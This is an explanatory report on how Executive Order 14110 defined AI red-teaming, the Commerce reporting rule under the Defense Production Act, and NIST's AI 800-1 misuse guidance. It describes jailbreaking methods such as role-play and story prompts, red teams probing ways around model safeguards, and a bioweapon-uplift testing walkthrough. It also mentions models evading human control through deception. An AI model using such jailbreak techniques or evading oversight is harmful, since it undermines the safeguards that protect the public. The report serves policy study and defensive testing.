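# The definition of "AI red-teaming" in Executive Order 14110, and what became of it

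## What did the order mean by "AI red-teaming"?

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Section 3(d), one of the order's 33 definitions, defines "AI red-teaming", which loosely means testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. The definition mattered because later sections required the developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of such tests to the government, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that deals with technical standards, to write guidance on how to run them.

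An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way. An order cannot by itself create new powers over private companies, so this one relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The full text, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ends with the usual provisions that agencies must stay within existing law and available funds, and that nobody gains a right to enforce the order against the government in court. Its definitions apply only "for purposes of this order", so section 3(d) did not define red-teaming for US law in general.

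### Red teams before the order

A red team is a group that tests an organisation or system by acting as its adversary would. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the term to the US military of the 1960s, when planners who modelled Soviet behaviour called that side red and their own side blue. Computer security borrowed the name for people who attack a network with its owner's permission to learn where a real intruder would get in. NIST's glossary defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities", and a *red team exercise* as a "simulated adversarial attempt" to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. Both definitions require an attacker, real or imagined, and something the attacker wants to break.

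When people applied the word to chatbots, it no longer always had that meaning. The Georgetown University think tank CSET noted in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* that red-teaming a language model might involve no hacking. Instead, the tester types requests in plain English, looking for a wording (a "jailbreak") that gets the model past its developer's restrictions.

The public saw this kind of testing at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence invited anyone at the conference to attack eight language models. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the suppliers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to the organisers' summary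 in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Participants tried, for instance, to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. The tricks that worked best, such as asking the model to play a role or write a story, were hard to tell from ordinary use.

The White House had announced the event in May, and its science office advised on the design. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for that office, concluded from the event that outside red-teaming could find risks of bias, discrimination and privacy loss as well as risks to safety and security. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, a group backed by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, defined red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products"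 in search of harmful capabilities, outputs or infrastructural threats. It also admitted "a lack of clarity" about the term. So by the time Biden signed the order, people were already using the term broadly and a little loosely, and the drafters adopted something close to that usage.

### The wording of section 3(d)

The opening of section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The rest of the section describes only what is usual. The testing happens "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI", and the people who do it are "most often" dedicated red teams "that adopt adversarial methods". A test can therefore lack the controlled environment, the developer's cooperation, the dedicated team and even the adversarial methods, and still be AI red-teaming in the order's sense.

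The rest of the definition requires a structured effort with a certain purpose. The order doesn't define "structured". On an ordinary reading, the word covers nearly any test with a plan, a scope and a record of results, but not a user who happens upon a bad answer or an employee who casually tries to make a chatbot fail. The range of systems that can be tested is just as broad. Under section 3(e), "AI system" includes any software, hardware, application or tool that runs even partly on AI, so a spam filter qualifies as well as a chatbot.

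The examples of flaws widen the term further. They are "harmful or discriminatory outputs", "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", "limitations", and "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system", and the words "such as" before them leave the list open. Only misuse implies an adversary. An honest user may get a discriminatory output, and a limitation may be no more than a task the system does badly. Misuse also differs from the other flaws because a model that gives correct instructions for making a weapon is, in a narrow sense, working well, and the danger comes from the person asking.

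The security entries in NIST's glossary define red-teaming in terms of what an attacker could do, while section 3(d) defines it as a search for flaws and does not require a particular method. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, made the same comparison and concluded that the order's drafters had used red-teaming as "an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of tests".

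The term appears in only three places outside its definition. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to establish guidelines to help developers run red-teaming tests. Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) covered the test results in developers' reports to the government. Section 10.1(b)(viii)(A) had the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, recommend to agencies "external testing for AI, including AI red-teaming for generative AI". Only that last clause expressly ties red-teaming to external testing.

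### Four activities against the text

The Frontier Model Forum describes an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2023, in which biosecurity experts tried to get a model's help with a pathogen. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with the experts, taught them how to jailbreak its models, and gave them an interface without the monitoring it applies to public users. The method called for the company and the experts to agree beforehand on the most important threats, the barriers a bad actor would face, and the tasks that would show that a model could lower those barriers. The exercise counts as AI red-teaming on any reading of the order's definition, because it was structured, looked for risks of misuse, and also had the definition's optional features.

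A public jailbreak bounty, in which anyone may attack a model for prize money, has no dedicated team and usually no closed setting, but it can still qualify as AI red-teaming under the order if someone has organised it. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a bounty at DEF CON in August 2024 in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel from the model's own safety programme judged the reports and awarded the cash. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), a "flaw" meant behaviour that significantly violated the model's published documentation, and participants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce it. The judging and these rules gave the bounty ample structure. A company that only posts an address for complaints and occasionally pays for one has a much weaker claim to be red-teaming.

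Bias audits are harder to classify. Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and counts how often the tool prefers one group. This fits the wording of section 3(d) even though nobody plays an adversary, because it is structured testing for discriminatory outputs, which the section lists by name. But two other sections suggest that red-teaming is separate from this kind of audit. Section 4.1(a)(i)(C) deals with "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities" in a separate item from red-teaming. Section 10.1(b)(viii) puts red-teaming under (A) and testing against discriminatory outputs under (B), which would be odd if (A) already covered (B). The definition should probably take precedence, since overlapping items are common in lists of this sort. An audit that consists of reading a company's records and policies doesn't qualify, because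 it involves no test of the system.

A fixed multiple-choice benchmark, perhaps a thousand chemistry questions with an answer key, is the weakest candidate of the four. It is highly structured, but its purpose is ordinarily not to find flaws. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, distinguish common evaluations, which measure a system against expectations set in advance, from red-teaming, which looks for flaws, including ones nobody expected. The order also lists "benchmarks" separately from red-teaming. But a benchmark might still qualify because the definition includes "limitations", and a low score reveals one. And if the developer runs the questions to learn whether the model knows dangerous chemistry, the exercise looks for a risk of misuse, so section 3(d) seems to cover it. Whether the same questions fall within the definition can therefore depend on why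 someone asked them, and usually it is the developer who knows.

### What critics objected to

Geiger, who had been a judge at DEF CON 31, and Chopra welcomed the attention to testing but worried that the order conflated different kinds of it. Writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, they thought its definition arguably covered penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), bug bounties, programmes for receiving vulnerability reports, and automated scanning, each of which has its own method. A company that had done any one of these could then truthfully report that it had red-teamed its model, and readers of the report would learn little about what the company had checked. CSET similarly warned regulators after DEF CON 31 that without a common definition, a testing requirement would be "wide open for interpretation".

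Geiger and Chopra's other complaint was about law. US law gives some protection to people who probe computer systems in good faith. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks, has an exemption for security research, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits liability for sharing certain information. Both concern security, so someone who coaxes a chatbot into racist answers is doing AI red-teaming under section 3(d) but may not be doing "security research" under either statute. The order's drafters used one term for bias testing and security testing without giving bias testers the same protection, and Geiger and Chopra found that the order did not address independent researchers at all. They asked agencies to say whether existing protections covered such work, and to extend them where they did not.

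In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticised Section 3(d) for leaving open which risks red-teaming can catch, who besides the developer should take part, how testers should document and report their findings, and whether red-teaming is enough on its own. To find out how people practised red-teaming, they examined six exercises (on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at DEF CON), surveyed 104 research papers, and read the public comments that NIST had received on the subject.

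The six exercises had little in common. Some used hand-picked experts as attackers, some used crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some used other language models. In two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release, while crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. The time limit led people to focus on harmful outputs that were easy to produce and neglect harder risks. Only half the exercises led to published examples of bad behaviour, and none came with a full account of costs. All six found problems. None led to a decision to withhold a model, but some of the models were already public, which limits what this shows.

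From this Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater", a display of safety that does little to provide it. They criticised how companies and officials invoked red-teaming more than the practice itself, which in every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their literature survey is weaker evidence than their case studies, because they searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming", and some of the variety among the 104 papers therefore comes from the search terms rather than from loose use of the word. The case studies are also limited, as the researchers acknowledge, because companies may do more than they disclose.

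Feffer and colleagues call red-teaming "ill-structured", with vague goals and no agreed measure of success. Yet "structured" is the only adjective in section 3(d) of the order without a hedge. If taken seriously, that word might exclude part of what companies had been calling red-teaming.

Other critics were less concerned with the term's boundaries than with red-teaming displacing other forms of accountability. The day after the signing, Brian J. Chen of the research institute Data & Society told Axios, in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*, that the popularity of red-teaming was "side-lining other necessary AI accountability mechanisms", such as assessments of how an algorithm affects people. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) had already warned against treating red-teaming as a seal of approval, since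 a red team can judge a system only on the tests it ran. It added that testing for "fairness" without an agreed definition will probably lead to a dispute over whether the result was fair.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay from Microsoft Research, discusses whose judgement decides what counts as harmful. It compares red-teaming with content moderation on social media, where companies' own engineers at first made those decisions and often underestimated what women and minorities faced. The comparison applies readily to the definition in section 3(d), which doesn't specify who judges what is "harmful" or "undesirable". It mentions "dedicated" teams, but not who staffs them or on what terms. In practice, testers range from salaried employees to volunteers and crowdworkers, some of them overseas.

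The essay also discusses harm to the testers. A red-teamer may have to think like a trafficker or a racist for hours and then read the model's responses. Gillespie and colleagues worry that this work could cause the kind of trauma that content moderators have reported, along with guilt at having played the part. They acknowledge that there is little research on red-teamers themselves, so the case for psychological harm rests largely on a reasonable analogy with moderators. The essay quotes the order as making developers of risky models "share the results of all red-team safety tests", but that sentence does not appear in the Federal Register text, whose reporting clause is worded more narrowly.

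### Whether the breadth was a mistake

One can defend section 3(d) as a sensible first step. Its drafters wanted a single term for tests as different as searching for bioweapons advice and searching for biased outputs, and NIST's security definition would have left out much of that. They had no settled practice to copy. NIST could add detail later, and Geiger and Chopra themselves thought its guidance might narrow the scope. Even Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea". CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, which draws on a workshop about AI testing, likewise says that some ambiguity "should be expected" in a practice that is still developing.

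The defence works well for two of the three places where the order uses the term. A broad term does no harm if the aim is to have NIST write about testing or agencies commission more of it. It works less well for a reporting duty, because officials who want to compare developers' results need to know that the developers ran the same sort of test. The timetable made this worse, because Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports and NIST 270 days to produce guidelines. For about six months, officials would have to rely on the broad definition, with only a short interim list of topics to supplement it. NIST could advise on good practice, but it had no power to amend section 3(d).

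The field was also somewhat more settled than the defence implies. Participants in CSET's workshop lacked agreed best practices, but they generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, which the order's drafters made optional. If the drafters had required such methods, the expert team and the jailbreak bounty would still have qualified. The hiring audit and most benchmarks would have needed another name, which the order in effect already gave them.

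Companies wanted more help than section 3(d) offered. Even firms with red-teaming experience asked for concrete guidance in the comments to NIST that Feffer and colleagues analysed. When CSET returned to DEF CON in August 2024, two weeks after NIST's deadline, its analysts found that the term had narrowed without official help. People now mostly used it to mean "prompt-based adversarial testing", and put attacks on the model's surrounding software in a separate category. This usage is much narrower than section 3(d) and leaves out AI systems that do not take prompts. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which reports on public exercises that included a 457-person trial with NIST in autumn 2024, still says that AI red-teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

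## What did developers have to report, and under what legal power?

Section 4.2(a) was the only part of the order that tied red-teaming to a duty on private companies. By 28 January 2024, the Secretary of Commerce had to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Developers had to provide their information "on an ongoing basis". Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they trained models themselves.

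### Which developers the duty covered

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels (for instance, by predicting the next word of a text). The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception.

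Safeguards did not affect whether a model met the definition. A model that refused every question about pathogens still met it if it was capable of answering them. This is sensible, since testers often find prompts that get models to answer questions they had refused.

The definition is hard to apply in advance. Nobody knows how well a model performs at dangerous tasks until it has been trained and tested, yet the duty to report began while a company was still planning to train. The drafters therefore based the duty on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer could estimate without deciding whether its model was dangerous. Section 4.2(b) told the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting. Until then, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological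 sequence data, such as DNA.

The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a reportable model. Real clusters run well below their maximum, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation the same job takes about 29 days, so the threshold covered clusters that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, and the same cluster at 40% utilisation would pass it in 42 minutes. A laboratory could therefore have to report a biological model without owning anything close to a reportable cluster.

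The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* objected to basing the reporting threshold on computing power, which it called a poor measure of risk because a smaller model that performs better may be more dangerous. It suggested thresholds based on performance instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, agreed in its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) that computing power is an imperfect measure, but thought it the best one available. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If so, a model as capable as one at the threshold would need only an eighth as much computing power two years later, and would not have to be reported unless officials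 lowered the threshold. A performance threshold would avoid that problem, but a company couldn't use it to determine whether to report a model it had not yet trained.

### What went into a report

A developer had to report on three subjects. The first was its current and planned training activities, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model weights (the learned parameters someone would need to copy to run the model) and how they were protected from theft. The third was the model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST", along with any measures, such as mitigations, the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

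The order required companies to report test results but did not require them to run any tests. A company that had never red-teamed its model could truthfully answer that it had no results. This would have mattered more for a newcomer than for the leading developers, which had already promised to test their models and share safety information.

Until NIST finished its guidance, the order's interim list covered the results of any red-team testing that a company had conducted on four hazards:

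- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them
- using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events"
- self-replication or propagation.

The list of subjects to report on omits discriminatory outputs, although section 3(d) names them, so a developer that had tested its model for racial bias did not have to report the result. It also omits chemical and nuclear weapons, although section 3(k) mentions both. The list made the broad definition less of a problem, because officials could expect companies to report on the same subjects. But each company could still choose its own test, and "influence real or virtual events" could mean anything from election propaganda to opening a valve.

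### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls and surveys defence industries, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. BIS sent it to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it that week as a way to make companies "share with us the results – the safety data – so we can review it", according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. On 29 January, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report (Norman-Diamond 2024, Fox News).

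Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described a more ambitious purpose. Carrier Management (2024) quotes him as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Section 4.2(a) could help officials judge whether a system was safe, but it gave them no power to stop its release.

The clearest hints about what BIS asked come from comments by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group with nearly 400 members that asked BIS to revise parts of the survey. The comments indicate that BIS had collected scores on general benchmarks and asked about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They also suggest that it asked about pausing development and about outside evaluators, who SIIA thought were rarely in a position to judge whether a model is fit to deploy. If so, BIS was already asking for more than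 red-team results. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that companies had notified it of their red-team results and training plans.

### The proposed rule and its calendar

BIS later called the January survey a "pilot", in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The permanent version was to be a regulation, which BIS published in draft in the Federal Register of 11 September 2024. A proposed rule binds nobody until the agency issues a final one. This draft copied section 3(d) almost word for word, changing only the opening of its second sentence, and so would have carried the order's definition of AI red-teaming into federal regulations. BIS altered the thresholds slightly more:

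| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10²³ operations | left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, in one datacenter, with links over 100 Gbit/s | more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with links over 300 Gbit/s, in any number of datacenters |

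Suppose the rule had been in effect by early 2025, and a company decided that March to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in June. By 15 April it would have to email BIS a list of every above-threshold run or cluster it planned up to 15 October. If BIS sent its questions on 22 April, the company would have 30 days, until 22 May, to answer. It could describe the planned run and its security, but it would have no red-team results because the model would not exist yet. The company would get 14 days to fix any answers BIS found incomplete, or seven days if BIS only wanted a clarification.

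The company would report the run again on 15 July. Say training ends in August, the red team works through September, and the model goes on sale on 1 October. The next notice is due on 15 October. If BIS sends its questions a week later, the company has until 21 November to hand over the test results, seven weeks after the release. BIS could ask about early tests in July, but none of the deadlines depended on the release date, so the rule could easily have failed to achieve Buchanan's aim of knowing that a system was safe before its release. If the company then planned no more large runs or clusters, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, the last time on 15 July 2027.

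BIS promised to keep the reported information confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest American business lobby, told BIS that it had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for annual ones instead. Its members thought the estimate of hours was too low, because a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computers, test the models and forecast customer demand. CCIA, another trade group, would have accepted reports twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions (*Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for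 Advanced AI Models*, 2024). The complaint about hours is plausible, but none of these trade groups offered its own figure. Annual reports would also have been too infrequent, because a cluster at the threshold could complete a reportable training run in a month, and a company could plan, train and release a model between reports.

MIRI supported quarterly notices but asked BIS to also require prompt reports, perhaps within a business week, when a company decided on a large training run it had not announced. Otherwise, a developer might start a risky run just after filing.

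### What the draft left out

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, supported the rule but found a gap in it. The order had tied red-team results to NIST's guidance and, until that existed, to the four hazards. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR noted that the operative text, the part of the draft that would become law, mentioned neither. BIS repeated the hazards in its introductory explanation, but companies' legal duties would come from the operative text, which simply required results in "relevant AI red-team testing". METR proposed restoring the hazards and adding a reference to NIST AI 800-1, the institute's draft guidance on misuse.

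With the hazards omitted, a company reading the rule would not know which tests counted as relevant, because it would have only the broad definition copied from section 3(d) to go by. BIS could still have asked about bioweapons. Under the draft, its questions had to cover the order's three subjects but could go further, and BIS added a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models or to national security risks. The introduction says section 4.2(a)(i) mandates this fourth subject, but the order lists only three.

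METR also noticed a problem with a phrase that BIS had taken from the order, which asked companies to describe "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". On many tests, a higher score means a more dangerous model, as when the test measures how much the model helps someone plan a biological attack. METR proposed "improve safety" instead. Nobody would have seriously misread the original, but the wording suggests that its drafters thought of red-teaming as a test that a good model passes, even though some of the most important tests measure harmful ability.

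METR's list of results that BIS might request includes accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, alongside attempts to jailbreak a model and experiments that compare people planning a biological attack with and without an AI's help. METR evidently thought a survey on red-teaming could include benchmarks with fixed questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also wanted wider reporting. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked on its behalf for fuller reports on red-teaming and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies.

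### The power to demand information

The legal basis for the reporting requirements was section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555). It lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. Congress added in 2003 that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Before using it, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

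BIS therefore had to connect dual-use foundation models with national defence. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and security software already used AI and would soon need these models to stay competitive. BIS said the government had to know how many companies were building them, in case it needed to encourage more to do so. The government also had to know whether an enemy could disable or steal the models, and whether they were reliable, since an unpredictable model could kill people if a contractor built it into a weapon. Red-team results also mattered because adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons, and the defence industry would have to prepare.

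Critics thought this stretched the Act too far. Mehra (2025), writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, conceded in *Executive Orders on AI* that Biden had "plausibly derived" the reporting duty from section 705. But she argued that the information must serve the Act's own purposes, and that presidents had historically used the Act to secure scarce goods in a crisis, whereas AI was not scarce. She suspected that the reports were really meant to inform future regulation, and suggested that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, which makes them hesitant to read vague statutory language as granting powers of great economic or political significance.

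Part of this argument rests on the wrong passages. To show that the duty addressed "generic societal harms", Mehra quotes the order's opening statements of purpose and policy, which mention fraud, bias, lost jobs and the labelling of AI content. Section 4.2(a) itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and the hazards it lists for the interim include bioweapons and cyberattacks but not bias. Her doubts are stronger about the fourth subject in the proposed rule, which covered safety and reliability in general. She also accepts that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses as a defence against foreign adversaries, which is close to what section 4.2(a) did.

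The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, went further in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, calling the order "clearly an overreach" and a "backdoor licensing regime". The second charge doesn't fit the text, which didn't require companies to get permission to train or release a model. The group also doubted that AI could pose the dangers the order named, pointing out that a $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medallist at the Mathematical Olympiad was still unclaimed. Models reached gold-medal standard in 2025, which weakened that argument. The group's worry about giving any president broad power over a new industry doesn't depend on what the models can do.

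The fullest defence of the rule's legality came from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), he admitted that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994, and that indefinite quarterly reporting was new. But he found nothing in the Act that forbids it. Congress had also widened "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used the Act for non-military ends, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock thought critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal, which seems right given the wording of section 705. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment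 on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have settled the question of their legality.

The same Act contains much stronger powers. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published in Lawfare, explains that Biden had relied on Title VII of the Act, which includes the power to gather information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, under which the government can put its own orders first and perhaps force a company to accept contracts it doesn't want. Rozenshtein called the move from one to the other "an enormous escalation".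 Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the statute doesn't cover AI, but requiring a developer to answer questions about a model doesn't set a precedent for requiring it to build a different one.

No court appears to have ruled on the reporting duty. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, announced a lawsuit in *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), but its complaint, *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), made only a freedom-of-information claim for records about how the government was carrying out the order. *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) mentions Hegseth's threat to use the Act, but the case was about penalties the government imposed on Anthropic after the company criticised it. As Bullock pointed out, a challenge to the duty would probably have had to come from a developer that owed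 reports. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for changes in their comments on the proposed rule, such as twice-yearly reports and limits on how officials could use the information, but neither objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

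## What guidance did NIST produce for the tests?

Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order required NIST to produce guidelines by 26 July 2024 to help AI developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", run red-teaming tests. NIST also had to write broader guidance on managing the safety of such models and help make testing environments available. The assignment did not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.

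Developers did not have to follow NIST's guidelines, but section 4.2(a) required them to report the results of red-team tests based on that guidance. The rule proposed in September 2024 did not require the reported tests to be based on the guidelines.

### What NIST heard

NIST asked the public for advice in December 2023. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes good-faith security research, answered that testing should be one part of a programme that also includes risk assessment and plans for responding to incidents. Mitchell (2024), in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*, reported that the council also stressed the distinction between security and non-security testing. Finding a way to steal users' data takes different skills from finding racial bias. IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*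 asked that outside testers have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do the work properly.

In February 2024, a NIST official described the assignment at a Carnegie Mellon workshop, which the university wrote up in *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Hoda Heidari, whose group had compared the six industry exercises, proposed questions that guidelines should make testers answer. Before a test, they should settle whether they are testing the model alone or the whole product, which threat they have in mind, who is on the team and what would count as success. During the test, the questions are how much time, computing power and access the team has, and whether a real adversary would have similar resources. Afterwards, someone has to decide who may see the findings, who can verify them and who will fix the problems.

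The participants disagreed about whether red-teaming had to be adversarial, and the write-up called for a "functional definition". Its paraphrase of section 3(d) describes red-teaming as "using adversarial methods" but omits the order's qualifier "most often", so it seems that even specialists could read the definition as stricter than it was.

### The releases of 26 July 2024

The Commerce Department announced five products on the day of the deadline. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) counts two new resources and three final versions of earlier drafts. Two of the final documents bear on red-teaming:

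- The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) covers many risks of generative AI, including bias. It discusses red teams made up of members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with AI tools.
- SP 800-218A, a guide to developing AI models securely, treats red-teaming as one of several ways to look for vulnerabilities.

The two new resources were Dioptra, free software for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance, and a document called NIST AI 800-1. NIST listed both under its red-teaming assignment. AI 800-1 came closest to what section 4.1(a)(ii) required, but at the deadline it was only a draft for comment.

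### What AI 800-1 told developers to do

The US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, wrote both drafts of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The first appeared in 2024 and the expanded version on 15 January 2025. Both set seven objectives. In the 2025 wording, a developer should identify the risk of misuse, plan to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, mitigate it before release, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose what it has done. Under each objective, the institute suggests practices and the records a developer could keep to show it followed them.

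The glossary of AI 800-1 repeats section 3(d)'s definition of AI red-teaming, but the practices use the term much more narrowly. Practice 4.1 covers measuring what a model can do, for example with benchmarks. Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming, meaning tests of whether an attacker could get past the model's safeguards. AI 800-1 also recommends red teams for testing defences against theft and for checking whether misuse can escape detection. All three uses involve an adversary. If reports to the government had ever been based on AI 800-1, a company could have argued that its model's score on a set of biology questions was not a red-team result, even though the test might fit section 3(d)'s definition.

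Under the 2025 draft, a developer prepares by writing threat profiles. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks would lead to harm, and which of those tasks the model could help with. The developer then gives the red team a definite goal and a measure of success. The developer chooses people who are likely to reach that goal, taking into account their expertise and independence, and considers waiving terms of service and legal liability that might hinder their work.

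The red team should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. If the team has less time or skill than the attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it deeper access or splitting a hard task into pieces. The developer should also determine the least access the team needs to succeed, on a range from the ordinary customer interface to the model's weights.

Afterwards, the developer records the goal, the team's make-up and resources, how far the team got, and what the testers thought of the outcome. If the developer adds safeguards in response, it should consider repeating the exercise. If it still can't manage the risk adequately, it should decide whether to change or delay the release.

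### From test results to real-world risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that test results can overstate or understate a model's risk. A model may do well on an inexpensive benchmark and still be of little use to an attacker, who also needs materials, equipment and a way to cause harm with them. A red team may also fail where a more patient attacker would succeed, and people keep finding new ways around safeguards after a model's release.

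The institute suggests choosing substitute tasks that are no harder than causing the real harm. If a capable team can't do the substitute task, it probably couldn't cause the real harm either. Success at the substitute task shows much less, but it is a reason to run a more realistic and expensive test. The institute also suggests a "margin of safety", a buffer in case the real risk is higher than the measured one. It recommends a larger buffer for severe or uncertain risks but gives no method for calculating it.

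Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It might follow the 2025 draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse and start by imagining a lone actor with little expertise who wants to obtain a known transmissible agent. Biologists and government officials help the company list the obstacles this person would face. The model might help with some of them, such as poor laboratory technique, but not with others, such as the lack of a laboratory. The company also has to ask how much the model adds to what this person could already find online, which the institute calls marginal risk.

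The company begins with an automated benchmark of several hundred questions. A very low score would be reassuring, but leading models often matched human experts on simple tasks when the institute wrote the appendix, so the company will probably need harder tests. It then asks the model for help with longer laboratory tasks, and specialists grade the answers for accuracy and practicality.

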